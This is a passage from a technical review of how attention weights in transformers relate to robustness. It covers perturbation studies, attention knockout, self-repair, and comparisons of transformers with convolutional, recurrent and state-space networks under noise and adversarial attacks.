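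They also report that letter case barely affected two reasoning models, but these models scored too low for the result to mean much. Qwen3-4B-Thinking got 3.7 per cent on MMLU-Pro and gpt-oss-20B got 0.3 per cent, far below what guessing would achieve, so the test probably failed to record their answers properly. The attention shifts were small only in absolute terms. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, attention to the answer on MMLU-Pro rose from 0.4 to 0.6 per cent with alternating capitals, a proportional rise similar to Llama's.

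### How much of the change attention explains

In *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure*, Alleman, Mamou and colleagues (2021) examined how much attention contributes to changes in a text's representation. They swapped neighbouring words in English sentences and compared BERT's hidden states before and after. The states changed more when the two words belonged to different phrases, and more still when the words were far apart in the sentence's grammatical structure. This dependence on grammar was stronger in deeper layers.

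Attention weights also changed little in the early layers and more in the later ones. When Alleman and colleagues controlled statistically for the change in attention, the link between grammatical distance and changed hidden states weakened but didn't disappear. They conclude that attention explains part of the link and that changes inherited from earlier layers explain some of the rest. Attention may not cause even the part it explains statistically, since changes from earlier layers alter both the attention weights and the values.

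In untrained networks with the same architecture, hidden states changed by about the same amount in every layer and for every kind of swap. These networks already had links between all the tokens, so the growing sensitivity to grammar must come from what networks learn in training.

In *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) are similarly cautious about attention. They study models adapted with LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to a model's frozen ones. They divide the change in each segment of the output into "attention reallocation" and drift in the values, much like the division into weight and value paths. Their value term uses the new attention weights, so it also includes the product of the weight change and the value change.

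Li and colleagues call shifted attention a "diagnostic proxy" rather than a complete causal explanation. Their training method penalises changes of meaning in individual segments and limits the growth of the added query and key matrices. It made several summarisation models more stable on some measures, but they report no attention measurements and leave testing the two penalties separately to future work. It is therefore unclear whether steadier attention caused the gains.

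Their results also show that an output can change a lot without getting worse. When a news article was paraphrased, one model trained this way produced an almost completely different summary, with word-level edits equal to 89 per cent of the summary's length, but the summary's overlap with a human-written reference changed by only 0.6 per cent.

### Typos and rewording in current models

Larger models generally make fewer errors when the input contains typos. Tsuji and colleagues inserted one random letter or digit into the most important token of each definition. Every model had answered all the clean definitions correctly, so any error was due to the typo. The error rate was 14 per cent for Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, 7 per cent with 9 billion and 5 per cent with 27 billion. But each model was tested on the definitions where it was most confident, and larger models may have started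 with wider gaps between the right word and the runner-up. If so, part of their advantage comes from greater initial confidence rather than better correction of typos.

However, large models can also be sensitive to typos. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) simulates typing errors on keyboards for different languages and reports noticeable drops in performance in both small and large models. The drops were largest in tasks that required reasoning or text generation, and adding more worked examples to the prompt did not help.

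Changes that leave the meaning intact can also alter a model's answer. *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) changed the names of people or the way numbers were written in 677 school mathematics problems. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave a different answer in 28.8 to 45.1 per cent of cases, and rewritten numbers were more disruptive than new names. Some of these answers may already have been unstable, since rounding alone can flip a model's answers to such problems.

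Studies disagree about whether sensitivity to wording shrinks as models grow. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) finds that sensitivity falls steadily with size within a model series and that training a model to follow instructions also reduces it. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that sensitivity does not disappear with scale. In the Llama 2 chat models, the standard deviation of scores across prompts rose slightly, from 0.133 in the 7-billion version to 0.156 in the 70-billion version. The larger model's scores with its best and worst prompts differed by 45 points. These models date from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

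Part of the disagreement may come from confusing typical cases with worst cases. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites one study in which larger models were more robust and another in which even strong models did much worse with the least favourable wording. Both findings can be true, since a function can have low average sensitivity but high maximum sensitivity. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) describes more capable models as generally more robust but sometimes overly sensitive to particular phrases.

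Some tests find no clear effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) has four models choose which of two things to attend to first, such as a watercolour painting or a dog left out in the rain. Rewording 262 of these prompts caused no statistically reliable change in how often the models put the living being first. The test measures preference rather than accuracy, and two judges had to approve each new wording, which probably excluded the most disruptive rewordings.

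High accuracy also limits how much sensitivity a test can detect. If a model answers 95 per cent of the questions correctly under each of two wordings, switching between them can change whether its answer is right on at most 10 per cent of the questions. At 50 per cent accuracy, the switch could do so on every question. This may help explain why, across 132,000 prompt variants in *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), the prompts that performed best also varied least. A stronger model may also look less sensitive on an old test partly because the test is too easy for it.

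## What happens when attention weights alone are altered

A perturbed input changes both attention weights and values, so a resulting error could come from either. To isolate the effect of the weights, researchers run a network on an unchanged input and overwrite some of its attention weights. The values in the altered layer stay the same. Values in later layers change because those layers receive different hidden states, but the altered weights are the only source of that change.

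### Different weights, same prediction

Some early tests of this kind came from a dispute over whether attention weights explain a network's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mostly used bidirectional LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a text word by word in both directions. In these models, a single attention layer averages the hidden states of all the words, and the prediction depends only on that average.

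"Attention is not Explanation" kept the hidden states fixed and altered only the attention weights. One test shuffled the weights among the words 100 times per text. Another searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the predicted probabilities by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones "was", but the network's output was 0.01 with both. Shuffling the weights changed this output by a median of only 0.006.

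For many texts in every dataset, very different attention weights gave nearly the same prediction. The clearest exception was recognising diabetes in hospital records. For patients with the diagnosis, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, probably because only a few words in each record indicate the disease.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the search for alternative weights had too much freedom. A yes-or-no prediction depends on a single number, while an average film review has 179 tokens, each with its own weight. Requiring the weights to sum to one and the prediction to stay the same still leaves 177 degrees of freedom. The search also picked new weights for each text separately, and possibly no trained network would ever produce them.

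They also trained networks with equal weights for every word, to check whether the tasks needed attention at all. Then they trained a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. In some runs it used attention weights from the recurrent network, and in others it used weights from an "adversary", a second recurrent network trained to match the first one's predictions with different attention. The table gives F1 scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms and are at most 1.

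| Task | Recurrent, learned weights | Recurrent, equal weights | Simple, recurrent network's weights | Simple, equal weights | Simple, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.404 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.931 | 0.873 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.863 | 0.700 |
| Single sentences about films | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.812 | 0.592 |

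The learned weights contain information about which words matter, since they improve the results of a network that did not learn them. But equal weights lowered the recurrent network's score less than the simple network's on every task, and far less on diabetes (0.07 compared with 0.35). This is probably because each hidden state in a recurrent network already contains information about the surrounding words, so it matters less which states get the most weight.

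The adversaries matched the original predictions closely, but they had learned new hidden states as well as new weights, so their success doesn't show what happens when only the weights change. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the method on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but could not obtain different attention distributions.

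### Why reweighting can be harmless

Two tokens are enough to show why the weights sometimes don't matter. Suppose that their values are single numbers, *v*₁ and *v*₂, and that the answer is "yes" if the weighted average is positive. If the first token's weight changes by Δ*a*, the second token's changes by −Δ*a*, and the output changes by

$$\Delta o=\Delta a\,(v_1-v_2).$$

| Values | Output with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | With 0.5 and 0.5 | With 0.1 and 0.9 |
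|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 and 2.5 | 2.95 | 2.75 | 2.55 |
| 3 and −1 | 2.6 | 1 | −0.6 |

If the values are equal, reweighting them has no effect. With values of 3 and 2.5, the answer is "yes" whatever the weights are. A shift in attention can change the answer only in the last row. Real values are vectors, and shifting attention between them can change the answer only if they differ in a direction that later layers use for that particular question, however much they differ otherwise.

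This arithmetic applies to transformers too, and Jain and Wallace got comparable results when they computed the scores with scaled dot products, as transformers do. The effect may be larger or smaller in a transformer, though. Their recurrent networks had one attention distribution, just before the prediction. A transformer has many in every layer, and a shift in an early one alters the queries, keys and values of the layers above, so it has more ways to cause errors. On the other hand, a transformer's residual connections carry each token's earlier content past the attention layer, a path the recurrent networks lacked.

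### Blocking one token from another

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced a weight-only test for transformers called attention knockout. It sets the attention score between two chosen tokens to minus infinity in every head of a few neighbouring layers. The softmax then gives the blocked token a weight of zero and shares its attention among the others in proportion to their existing weights. If token *j* had a weight of *a* in one head, blocking it changes that head's output by

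$$\Delta o=\frac{a}{1-a}\,(o-v_j).$$

As with tiny changes, the effect of blocking a token depends on the token's weight and on how far its value lies from the current output. Blocking a token with 10 per cent of the weight moves the output by 11 per cent of that distance.

Geva and colleagues tested a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model had completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" ("Apple"). When they stopped the last token from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in a run of middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other words, which specify the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, and the layers where this mattered most came earlier. These figures are relative falls in probability, not rates of wrong answers. A 60 per cent fall takes a probability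 of 0.8 to 0.32, which may still be the highest of any token.

Later studies found a similar dependence. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) reports that blocking the subject and relation tokens in layers 10 to 20 caused large drops in performance in English and other languages. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) adapted the method to Mamba models, which pass information along the sequence without softmax attention. Cutting off the subject again lowered the right answer's probability, so the dependence is not limited to softmax attention.

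A knockout can also remove a correct answer. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, gave three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters a document to answer from. While each model wrote its answer, they removed attention's contribution from the relevant passage, which amounts to setting the weights on that passage to zero without redistributing them. The models then correctly stated only 10 to 17 per cent of the facts they had originally got right.

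When they left the text before the fact unchanged and cut the passage off only where the fact was due, the fact changed in just 32 per cent of cases. The text already written, and its stored keys and values, can still lead the model to the same fact. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found a similar indirect route within prompts, where information about the subject had already spread to other words before the last token attended to them.

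### A wrong answer that a knockout corrects

Whereas the experiments so far disrupted something that worked, Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, blocked attention to correct an error. They studied Laya, a 421-million-parameter encoder that chooses between answer options. Each option has a short name and a description, and the network computes the option's score at a marker token placed before it. The researchers moved every name onto another option's description, so "billing", for example, might precede a description of technical problems. A fine-tuned version of Laya then followed the misplaced name on 67 per cent of 320 questions.

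They chose which layers to block using two types of question and tested the choice on two others. The table shows results for the two test types, except in the last column, which covers all 320 questions with their original names.

| Attention blocked in layers 14 to 17 | Follows the misplaced name | Follows the right description | Right with original names |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 23.1% | 90.3% |
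| Marker to its option's name | 19.4% | 77.5% | 90.0% |
| Marker to its option's description | 90.6% | 3.8% | 88.4% |
| Marker to the question | 75.0% | 23.1% | 90.9% |
| Marker to the text being judged | 76.2% | 21.9% | 90.3% |

The input is the same in every row for the misplaced names, so attention to the names in these four layers causes most of the wrong answers. With the original names, blocking attention to either the name or the description has little effect, because the other supplies the same answer.

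The markers' average attention to each part of the input was nearly identical with the original and the swapped names. The errors therefore apparently came from a change in the values that attention passed on (the value path), not from a shift in attention. A knockout can correct either kind of error equally well, so a successful knockout doesn't show that the weights had changed.

A knockout that has no effect is also hard to interpret. Blocking the markers from attending to the text did not change accuracy with the original names, even when applied in all 28 layers, although answering a question about a text requires using it. Information from the text can still reach the markers through other tokens, or in the two transformer layers after the encoder, which mix all the tokens again.

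Different tests can give conflicting results for the same model. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), severing attention reduced factual recall by 31 per cent in GPT-2 XL, 11 per cent in a small Llama model and 8 per cent in a small Qwen model. But when the researchers instead blocked layers and counted how often the right facts appeared, Qwen's early attention layers mattered a great deal.

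### How later components compensate

Single heads matter much less than whole groups of connections. Khan and colleagues replaced Laya's 448 heads one at a time with their average outputs, and no replacement changed how often the model followed misplaced names by more than 8.8 percentage points. A head's share of attention on the names had almost no correlation with its effect (0.01). Replacing the ten most influential heads together lowered the rate only from 75 to 67 per cent, a much smaller drop than the four-layer knockout caused.

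One reason is that several heads can carry the same information. Another is that later parts of the network can partly compensate when an earlier part contributes less. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) named this behavior and showed that when one attention layer of a language model was removed, another layer compensated. It also showed that late feed-forward blocks normally lower the score of the leading token. If an earlier layer supports that token less, these blocks can lower its score less, which offsets part of the change. The models did this even if their training had never included randomly switching parts off.

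Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much the rest of the network compensates when a single head is altered on ordinary text. They replaced the head's output with its output for an unrelated text, which changes the head's weights and values together. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct next token without passing through later components. If that effect is 0.5 and replacing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3.

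They found such repair in many later heads across several model families, but the amount varied widely between heads and, for the same head, from token to token. On average some loss remained, but on some tokens the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so the prediction improved without the head.

Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation, which divides the hidden state by a number *S* proportional to its length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the network shortens the hidden state, so *S* falls to *S*′ and everything that remains counts for more. If nothing else reacts, the logit changes by

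$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D,$$

where Δ*D* is the change in the head's direct effect. With a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51. The logit falls by only 0.21, although no later component has done anything new. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for possibly 30 per cent of self-repair. Small sets of neurons in the feed-forward blocks contribute too, with different neurons active for different prompts.

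Self-repair is harder when the input is perturbed, because a changed word can disturb the backup heads along with the head they would replace. In tests that remove a single head, every other head starts from clean hidden states. Some GPT-2 heads do offset the damage from shuffled tokens, but the amount of self-repair measured in these tests doesn't show how well a network withstands a perturbation that reaches many heads.

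### Removing whole layers

Vision transformers tolerate even larger losses. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021), Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues removed the attention layer, the feed-forward layer or both from single blocks of trained networks, so that only the residual connection carried information past the removed part. Accuracy on ImageNet barely fell unless the removal was in the first block. When they removed layers from several blocks, accuracy declined gradually, and removing attention layers lowered it more than removing the same number of feed-forward layers.

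They also altered the weights alone, by letting each patch attend only to the class token and to patches within a certain distance. Accuracy fell gradually as that distance shrank. Removing attention between the same number of randomly chosen pairs of patches usually reduced accuracy much more. Removing all attention between patches had little effect in the last few blocks but a large effect in the first few. By the last blocks, the patches' hidden states hardly change, and the network is mainly collecting information in the class token.

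A shift in attention between patches is therefore more dangerous early in the network. However, a network that tolerates a missing block may not tolerate redirected attention, because attending to a misleading patch adds false information to the hidden states, which deleting a block does not.

### Capping attention to the class token

*Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (Ma, Garg and Lucey, 2026) shows how an effect of altered attention weights can build up over many layers. In large vision transformers trained without labels, a few background patches develop hidden states with extremely large norms and attract much of the class token's attention. In DINOv2-L, one such model, these patches first attended unusually strongly to the class token, with a weight that peaked at 0.40 in layer 15. Their norms grew sharply from about layer 17, and the class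 token's attention then shifted to them.

Using 100 photographs, the researchers tested whether the first step causes the others. In every layer, they capped the weight that any patch could give the class token and distributed the excess among the other tokens in proportion to their weights.

| Cap on attention to the class token | Length of abnormal patches' hidden states | Length for patches on objects | Class token's attention to abnormal patches |
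|---|---|---|---|
| None | 523 | 57 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 354 | 55 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 289 | 55 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 173 | 53 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 124 | 51 | 0.12 |

The cap doesn't limit the class token's own attention weights, yet the class token's attention to the abnormal patches fell by 60 per cent. The altered weights changed the patches' hidden states, which changed the attention weights in later layers. The class token's attention to these patches fell steadily as the cap tightened, which supports a causal link. Some of the fall may come from how Ma and colleagues selected the patches. They picked them for their extreme attention in the unmodified network, and almost any disturbance would make extreme cases less extreme. An equally large cut to some other attention would show how much of the fall this selection explains.

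Blocking all attention to the class token is a large change to the weights, but it improved the results of OpenCLIP, a network that matches pictures with words. The network labelled the regions of photographs more accurately on all six datasets tested. On one of them, the average overlap with the correct regions rose from 33 to 41 per cent.

### The route into a new position

Chen and colleagues prove that a difference between two prompts can spread to a new position only through attention, because tokens interact in no other way. If the prompts differ only in one passage, a token outside it starts with the same hidden state in both. In the first layer where that token's hidden states differ, its attention output must differ too.

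The proof doesn't show whether weights or values are responsible, but it usefully divides the difference in a token's attention output into three parts. The first comes from the changed passage, the second from other tokens whose states have already changed, and the third from unchanged tokens that now have different weights, so the third part is due to reweighting alone.

To compare these parts, Chen and colleagues changed a rule or a fact in the prompt and measured how that altered the probability of a given response. They then transferred one part at a time between the original and changed runs. The part from the changed passage reproduced 74 to 94 per cent of the effect, while pure reweighting reproduced 0 to 2 per cent.

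These figures are evidence against the idea that a changed passage affects the output by disturbing attention among all the other tokens. But the test of reweighting covers only unchanged tokens, which mostly come before the passage, because under a causal mask almost every later token has a different state after the first layer. The passage's own contribution also combines changed weights with changed values. And replacing "2024" with "2029" in a document is meant to change the answer, so it may work differently from a typo.

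### When a weight change alters the answer

Even when a change in attention weights reaches the output, it makes the top prediction wrong only if it eliminates the right token's lead over its strongest rival. Chen and colleagues measured this lead, the margin, as the difference in log-probability between the two tokens while gradually scaling down what attention contributed from a rule or from evidence. The table gives medians.

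| Share of the contribution removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following a rule | 4.69 | 3.25 | 2.06 | −1.94 | −4.06 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, stating a fact | 8.23 | 7.90 | 5.63 | −0.57 | −1.09 |
| Mistral 7B, stating a fact | 10.00 | 9.94 | 6.72 | 2.56 | 1.25 |

In a typical case, all three models still favored the right token after losing half the contribution. At the point where cutting off the evidence first changed the generated text, the median margin had been only 0.6, which makes the leading token less than twice as probable as its rival.

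For one head, the conditions fit into a single rough inequality. Let *u* be the direction in which the head's output raises a rival token's logit relative to the leader's, and let *r* be the share of the effect that the rest of the network makes up for. The rival overtakes if

$$(1-r)\;u\cdot\sum_j\Delta a_j\,v_j\;>\;\text{margin}.$$

The sum is zero if all the values are equal. If other heads carry the same information or later blocks compensate, *r* is close to one. The larger the margin, the more the weights must change.

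Suppose that changing the attention weights in one head would shift the gap between two logits by 0.5, and that the network compensates for 60 per cent of that shift. The remaining 0.2 is enough to close a gap of 0.04, the average in cases where rounding errors changed TinyLlama's answers. It would take 29 such heads, all shifting the gap in the same direction, to close the average gap of 5.7 in cases where the answers stayed the same. The patches aimed only at attention in DETR suggest that an attack can coordinate heads in this way.

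## Transformers compared with other architectures

In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that transformers are less sensitive to random noise in a single token than networks without self-attention. This comparison also tests the amplification argument, because if global attention were the main source of fragility, networks without it should be harder to disturb.

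### Noise in one token at a time

Vasudeva and colleagues add random noise to one patch of a picture, or to the embedding of one token in a text, and check whether the network's prediction changes. They repeat this for every token. Their sensitivity is the share of trials in which the prediction changes:

$$S=\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=1}^{T}\mathbf 1\bigl[f(X)\neq f(X^{(\tau)})\bigr]\right].$$

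*T* is the number of tokens, and *X*<sup>(τ)</sup> is the input with noise added to token τ. This measure adapts the average sensitivity of functions on bit strings by adding noise to a token instead of flipping a bit, and by dividing by the input length.

The researchers measured sensitivity on the training data to find out what kind of function each architecture tends to learn. On the image tasks, they compared networks with similar accuracy, which matters because a network that ignored its input would have zero sensitivity but poor accuracy.

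The comparison included convolutional networks, LSTMs and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain stacks of fully connected layers. It also included ConvMixer, which splits an image into patches, as a vision transformer does, but mixes them by convolution. MRPC and QQP are datasets of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the two sentences in a pair mean the same thing.

| Data | Transformers | Other networks |
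|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | ViT-simple 0.1%, ViT-small 0.5% | ResNet-18 8.3%, ConvMixer 8.3%, DenseNet-121 36.7% |
| SVHN, house numbers | ViT-small 1.5% | ResNet-18 5.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, clothing | ViT-small 1.0% | Convolutional network 4.5%, MLPs 5.1% and 5.6% |
| ImageNet, pretrained networks | ViT-L 1.9% | ConvNeXt 3.4% |
| MRPC | RoBERTa 0.2% | LSTM 15% |
| QQP | RoBERTa 3% | LSTM 9% |

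The transformers were less sensitive in every case, which fits the proofs that transformers are biased towards functions with low average sensitivity. ConvMixer's result suggests that splitting images into patches doesn't explain the difference. But ConvMixer also differs from a transformer in its feed-forward part, so the comparison doesn't isolate attention. On ImageNet, the transformer's sensitivity differed by less than a factor of two from that of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design.

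In their text experiments, Vasudeva and colleagues normalised the embeddings, so a typical entry had a size of about 1, and then added noise with a typical size of 3.9. Noise this large nearly erases the token, so adding it is closer to deleting a word than to changing it slightly. Noise about half as large gave similar results.

The LSTMs were most sensitive to tokens near the end of the text. RoBERTa was about equally sensitive to all positions, except for the class token. A version of RoBERTa with ReLU, a function that sets negative scores to zero, in place of the softmax was slightly less sensitive still (0.1 per cent on MRPC and 2 per cent on QQP). Vasudeva and colleagues suggest that the softmax makes a network more likely to rely on few tokens.

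The transformers' advantage shrank when the noise covered the whole input. With weaker noise on every pixel of the CIFAR-10 pictures, the prediction changed in 1.7 per cent of trials for ResNet-18 and 0.8 per cent for ViT-small, reducing the gap from 17-fold to twofold. On QQP, the gap between the LSTM and RoBERTa fell from threefold to about twofold. Dilution could explain this, since clean tokens can outweigh one noisy token but no clean tokens remain when the noise covers the whole input. Vasudeva and colleagues prefer the token-by-token measure because it separates the architectures more clearly, though it isn't necessarily the better guide to robustness for that reason.

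### From low sensitivity to robustness

To link sensitivity to robustness, they tested the CIFAR-10 networks on pictures with 14 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and compression. The two vision transformers were more accurate than ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 on almost all of them, including weather effects, which don't resemble random noise.

Architectures differ in many ways besides sensitivity, so the researchers also trained ViT-small to be less sensitive without changing its design. They trained one version on additional noisy images and penalized another when noise in a random patch changed its output. Both became less sensitive and more accurate on corrupted images, which supports a causal link. However, the gains were largest for noise and blur, and a network trained on noise should handle noise better even if lower sensitivity isn't the cause.

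If each symbol of a random string of 0s and 1s flips independently with probability δ, the answer changes with probability at most δ times the average sensitivity. MAJORITY on 101 symbols has an average sensitivity of 8.0, so if each symbol flips with probability 1 per cent, the answer changes at most 8 per cent of the time. Vasudeva and colleagues prove a different bound that uses maximum sensitivity, which is 51 for MAJORITY, so their upper limit in this example is about 50 per cent.

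Neither bound helps much against an attacker, who doesn't flip symbols at random.

### Word swaps in recurrent networks and transformers

Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019) did use chosen changes in an earlier comparison, *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*. They attacked an LSTM with an attention layer, BERT, and a three-layer version of BERT without pretraining, using 100 restaurant and business reviews that all three models had correctly classified as positive or negative. The table shows how often replacing one word flipped the classification.

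| Word replaced | LSTM | BERT | BERT without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 1.1% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Any word, by a synonym | 27% | 6% | 15% |
| Word with the most attention | 62% | 17% | 35% |
| Word with the least attention | 16% | 11% | 32% |
| Most influential word, found by a search | 79% | 52% | 53% |

The LSTM was usually the easiest to fool, but the small BERT was twice as vulnerable as the LSTM when the attack replaced the word that received the least attention. Self-attention therefore wasn't safer against every attack. When Hsieh and colleagues restricted the search to words that changed the sentence's representation as little as possible, the success rates hardly changed (78, 50 and 53 per cent). But human readers agreed with the original label for only 52 per cent of the altered reviews that fooled the LSTM and 69 per cent of those that fooled BERT. This suggests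 that many of these swaps had made the meaning less clear, so a changed answer wasn't clearly wrong.

The transformer also did better in translation. One typo per sentence lowered the LSTM's BLEU score from 25.1 to 13.4 and the transformer's from 34.9 to 26.0. The comparison wasn't matched, since Hsieh and colleagues trained the LSTM themselves on 453,000 sentence pairs but used a publicly available pretrained transformer.

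They considered the objection that changing one word can affect all the attention scores. They answered that in the first layer only one score per unchanged token changes, usually by very little. If the embeddings are scattered evenly in *d* dimensions, the expected change is at most a constant times 1/√*d*. In a simple recurrent network, by contrast, a changed word alters every later state.

The argument depends on the scattering, which is missing in the heads where Lovisotto and colleagues found clustered queries. A recurrent network can also shrink a change at every step, so a change that reaches every later state may alter each one only slightly. Measurements are more convincing. The same kind of attack changed the LSTM's embeddings by 83 per cent of their length on average and BERT's by 56 per cent. In one review, replacing "enjoyed" with "jammed" flipped BERT's answer but barely changed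 its attention weights, so an error doesn't require a large shift in attention.

### The ranking depends on the training data

Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared vision transformers with ResNets after pretraining on different numbers of images and fine-tuning on ImageNet. The table shows accuracy for ViT-B with 16-pixel patches and a ResNet-101. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range.

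| Pictures in first training | Corrupted pictures: ViT-B | ResNet-101 | One-step attack: ViT-B | ResNet-101 | Eight-step attack: ViT-B | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 52.2 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 14.7 | 14.3 | 2.0 |
| 12.8 million | 65.8 | 58.1 | 31.3 | 33.5 | 10.3 | 10.5 |
| 300 million | 67.7 | 59.0 | 22.9 | 30.6 | 5.4 | 8.1 |

More training data widened the transformer's lead on corrupted pictures but removed its lead under attack. A study that used only one of these datasets might have found a lead under attack or none, depending on the dataset. Model size also affects the comparison. ViT-B has 86 million parameters, while the ResNet has 45 million. A much larger transformer trained only on ImageNet was less accurate on corrupted pictures than a similarly large ResNet.

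The number of steps in an attack can also change the ranking. With 12.8 million training pictures, the ResNets did better than the transformers in all four pairs under the one-step attack, but worse in three of the four under the eight-step attack. Bhojanapalli and colleagues attribute this to the large linear layer that turns each patch into an embedding. This layer probably makes the first derivative a better guide to a pattern that works across a whole region, which is less of an advantage when the pattern can be corrected over several steps.

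Perturbations designed for one architecture hardly affected the other. When the networks were trained on 300 million images, attacks computed on ViT-B lowered the ResNet's accuracy by 2.5 points, and attacks computed on the ResNet lowered ViT-B's by 0.4. Robustness tests should therefore use attacks computed on the network being tested, because perturbations computed on a different one make almost any new architecture look robust. *Adventures of Trustworthy Vision-Language Models* (2023), a survey, similarly argues that most comparisons use methods originally designed for convolutional networks, which may miss weaknesses specific to transformers.

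### Matching the training

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) tried to remove these differences. They compared DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters, with ResNet-50, which has 25 million. After 100 passes through ImageNet, DeiT-S had an accuracy of 76.8 per cent and ResNet-50 had 76.9 per cent. They then adjusted the ResNet's training or design to see how much of the transformer's advantage remained.

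| Test | ResNet-50, usual training | ResNet-50, adjusted | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under a 100-step attack | 32.3 | 40.3 | 40.3 |
| Accuracy with four texture patches | 19.7 | 52.4 | 47.7 |
| Error score on corrupted pictures (lower is better) | 57.9 | 52.3 | 48.0 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet-A, hard natural photographs | 3.2 | 6.3 | 12.2 |
| Accuracy on pictures with altered textures | 8.3 | 10.8 | 13.0 |

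The first row is for networks trained on attacked pictures. Without this training, both scored zero at the same attack strength. The whole eight-point gap came from the activation function, the simple nonlinear function applied between matrix multiplications. ResNets normally use ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, while transformers use a smooth function called GELU. With GELU, the ResNet matched the transformer, and the two also tied under a stronger combination of attacks (35.5 per cent each).

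The texture patches covered up to a tenth of the image. DeiT-S had been trained with CutMix, which pastes pieces of other images into training images, and the ResNet had not. Training the ResNet with CutMix alone raised its accuracy from 19.7 to 49.1 per cent, and adding another form of augmentation raised it to 52.4 per cent. With ten patches instead of four, this ResNet led DeiT-S by 5.6 points.

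Bai and colleagues could not use the same training recipe for both networks in the attack test. DeiT's optimiser made the ResNet's training collapse, and the ResNet's recipe lowered DeiT's accuracy under attack to 31.9 per cent. A matched comparison can use the same training for both networks or the best available training for each, and the two approaches may give different results.

The transformer kept its lead on corrupted and unusual images, even against a larger ResNet with similar accuracy on ordinary images. A ResNet trained to imitate DeiT-S didn't become as robust, and Bai and colleagues concluded that the self-attention-like architecture was responsible for the transformer's robustness. However, the ImageNet-A result exaggerates the lead because, as Bhojanapalli and colleagues point out, that set was built from photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

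A year later, two of the same researchers questioned the explanation in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022). The team built convolutional networks that divide the picture into patches, combine information from larger neighbourhoods, and use fewer activation and normalisation layers. These networks had no attention but were at least as robust as transformers on unusual pictures. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) found no clear winner between transformers and modern convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt. A transformer's advantage over ResNets therefore can't be credited to attention without further evidence.

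Newer studies still tend to compare transformers with ResNets. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) compares similarly sized versions of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, that were trained with the same method. The transformers were more stable than the ResNets under every common perturbation tested. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports the same for CLIP models trained on one dataset and tested in six domains, but the transformers in that study were also much more accurate on clean pictures.

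### State-space models and local attention

State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, offer a closer test of global links. They can carry information across a whole sequence without comparing every pair of tokens. Instead, they read the tokens in order and update a state *h*:

$$h_t=A_t h_{t-1}+B_t x_t,\qquad y_t=C_t h_t .$$

In a state-space model with fixed matrices, a change to one token passes to later states through repeated multiplication by *A*, and it fades with distance if each multiplication shrinks it. In Mamba the matrices depend on the tokens, so a changed token can also alter how much of the earlier state is kept, much as it can alter the attention weights in a transformer.

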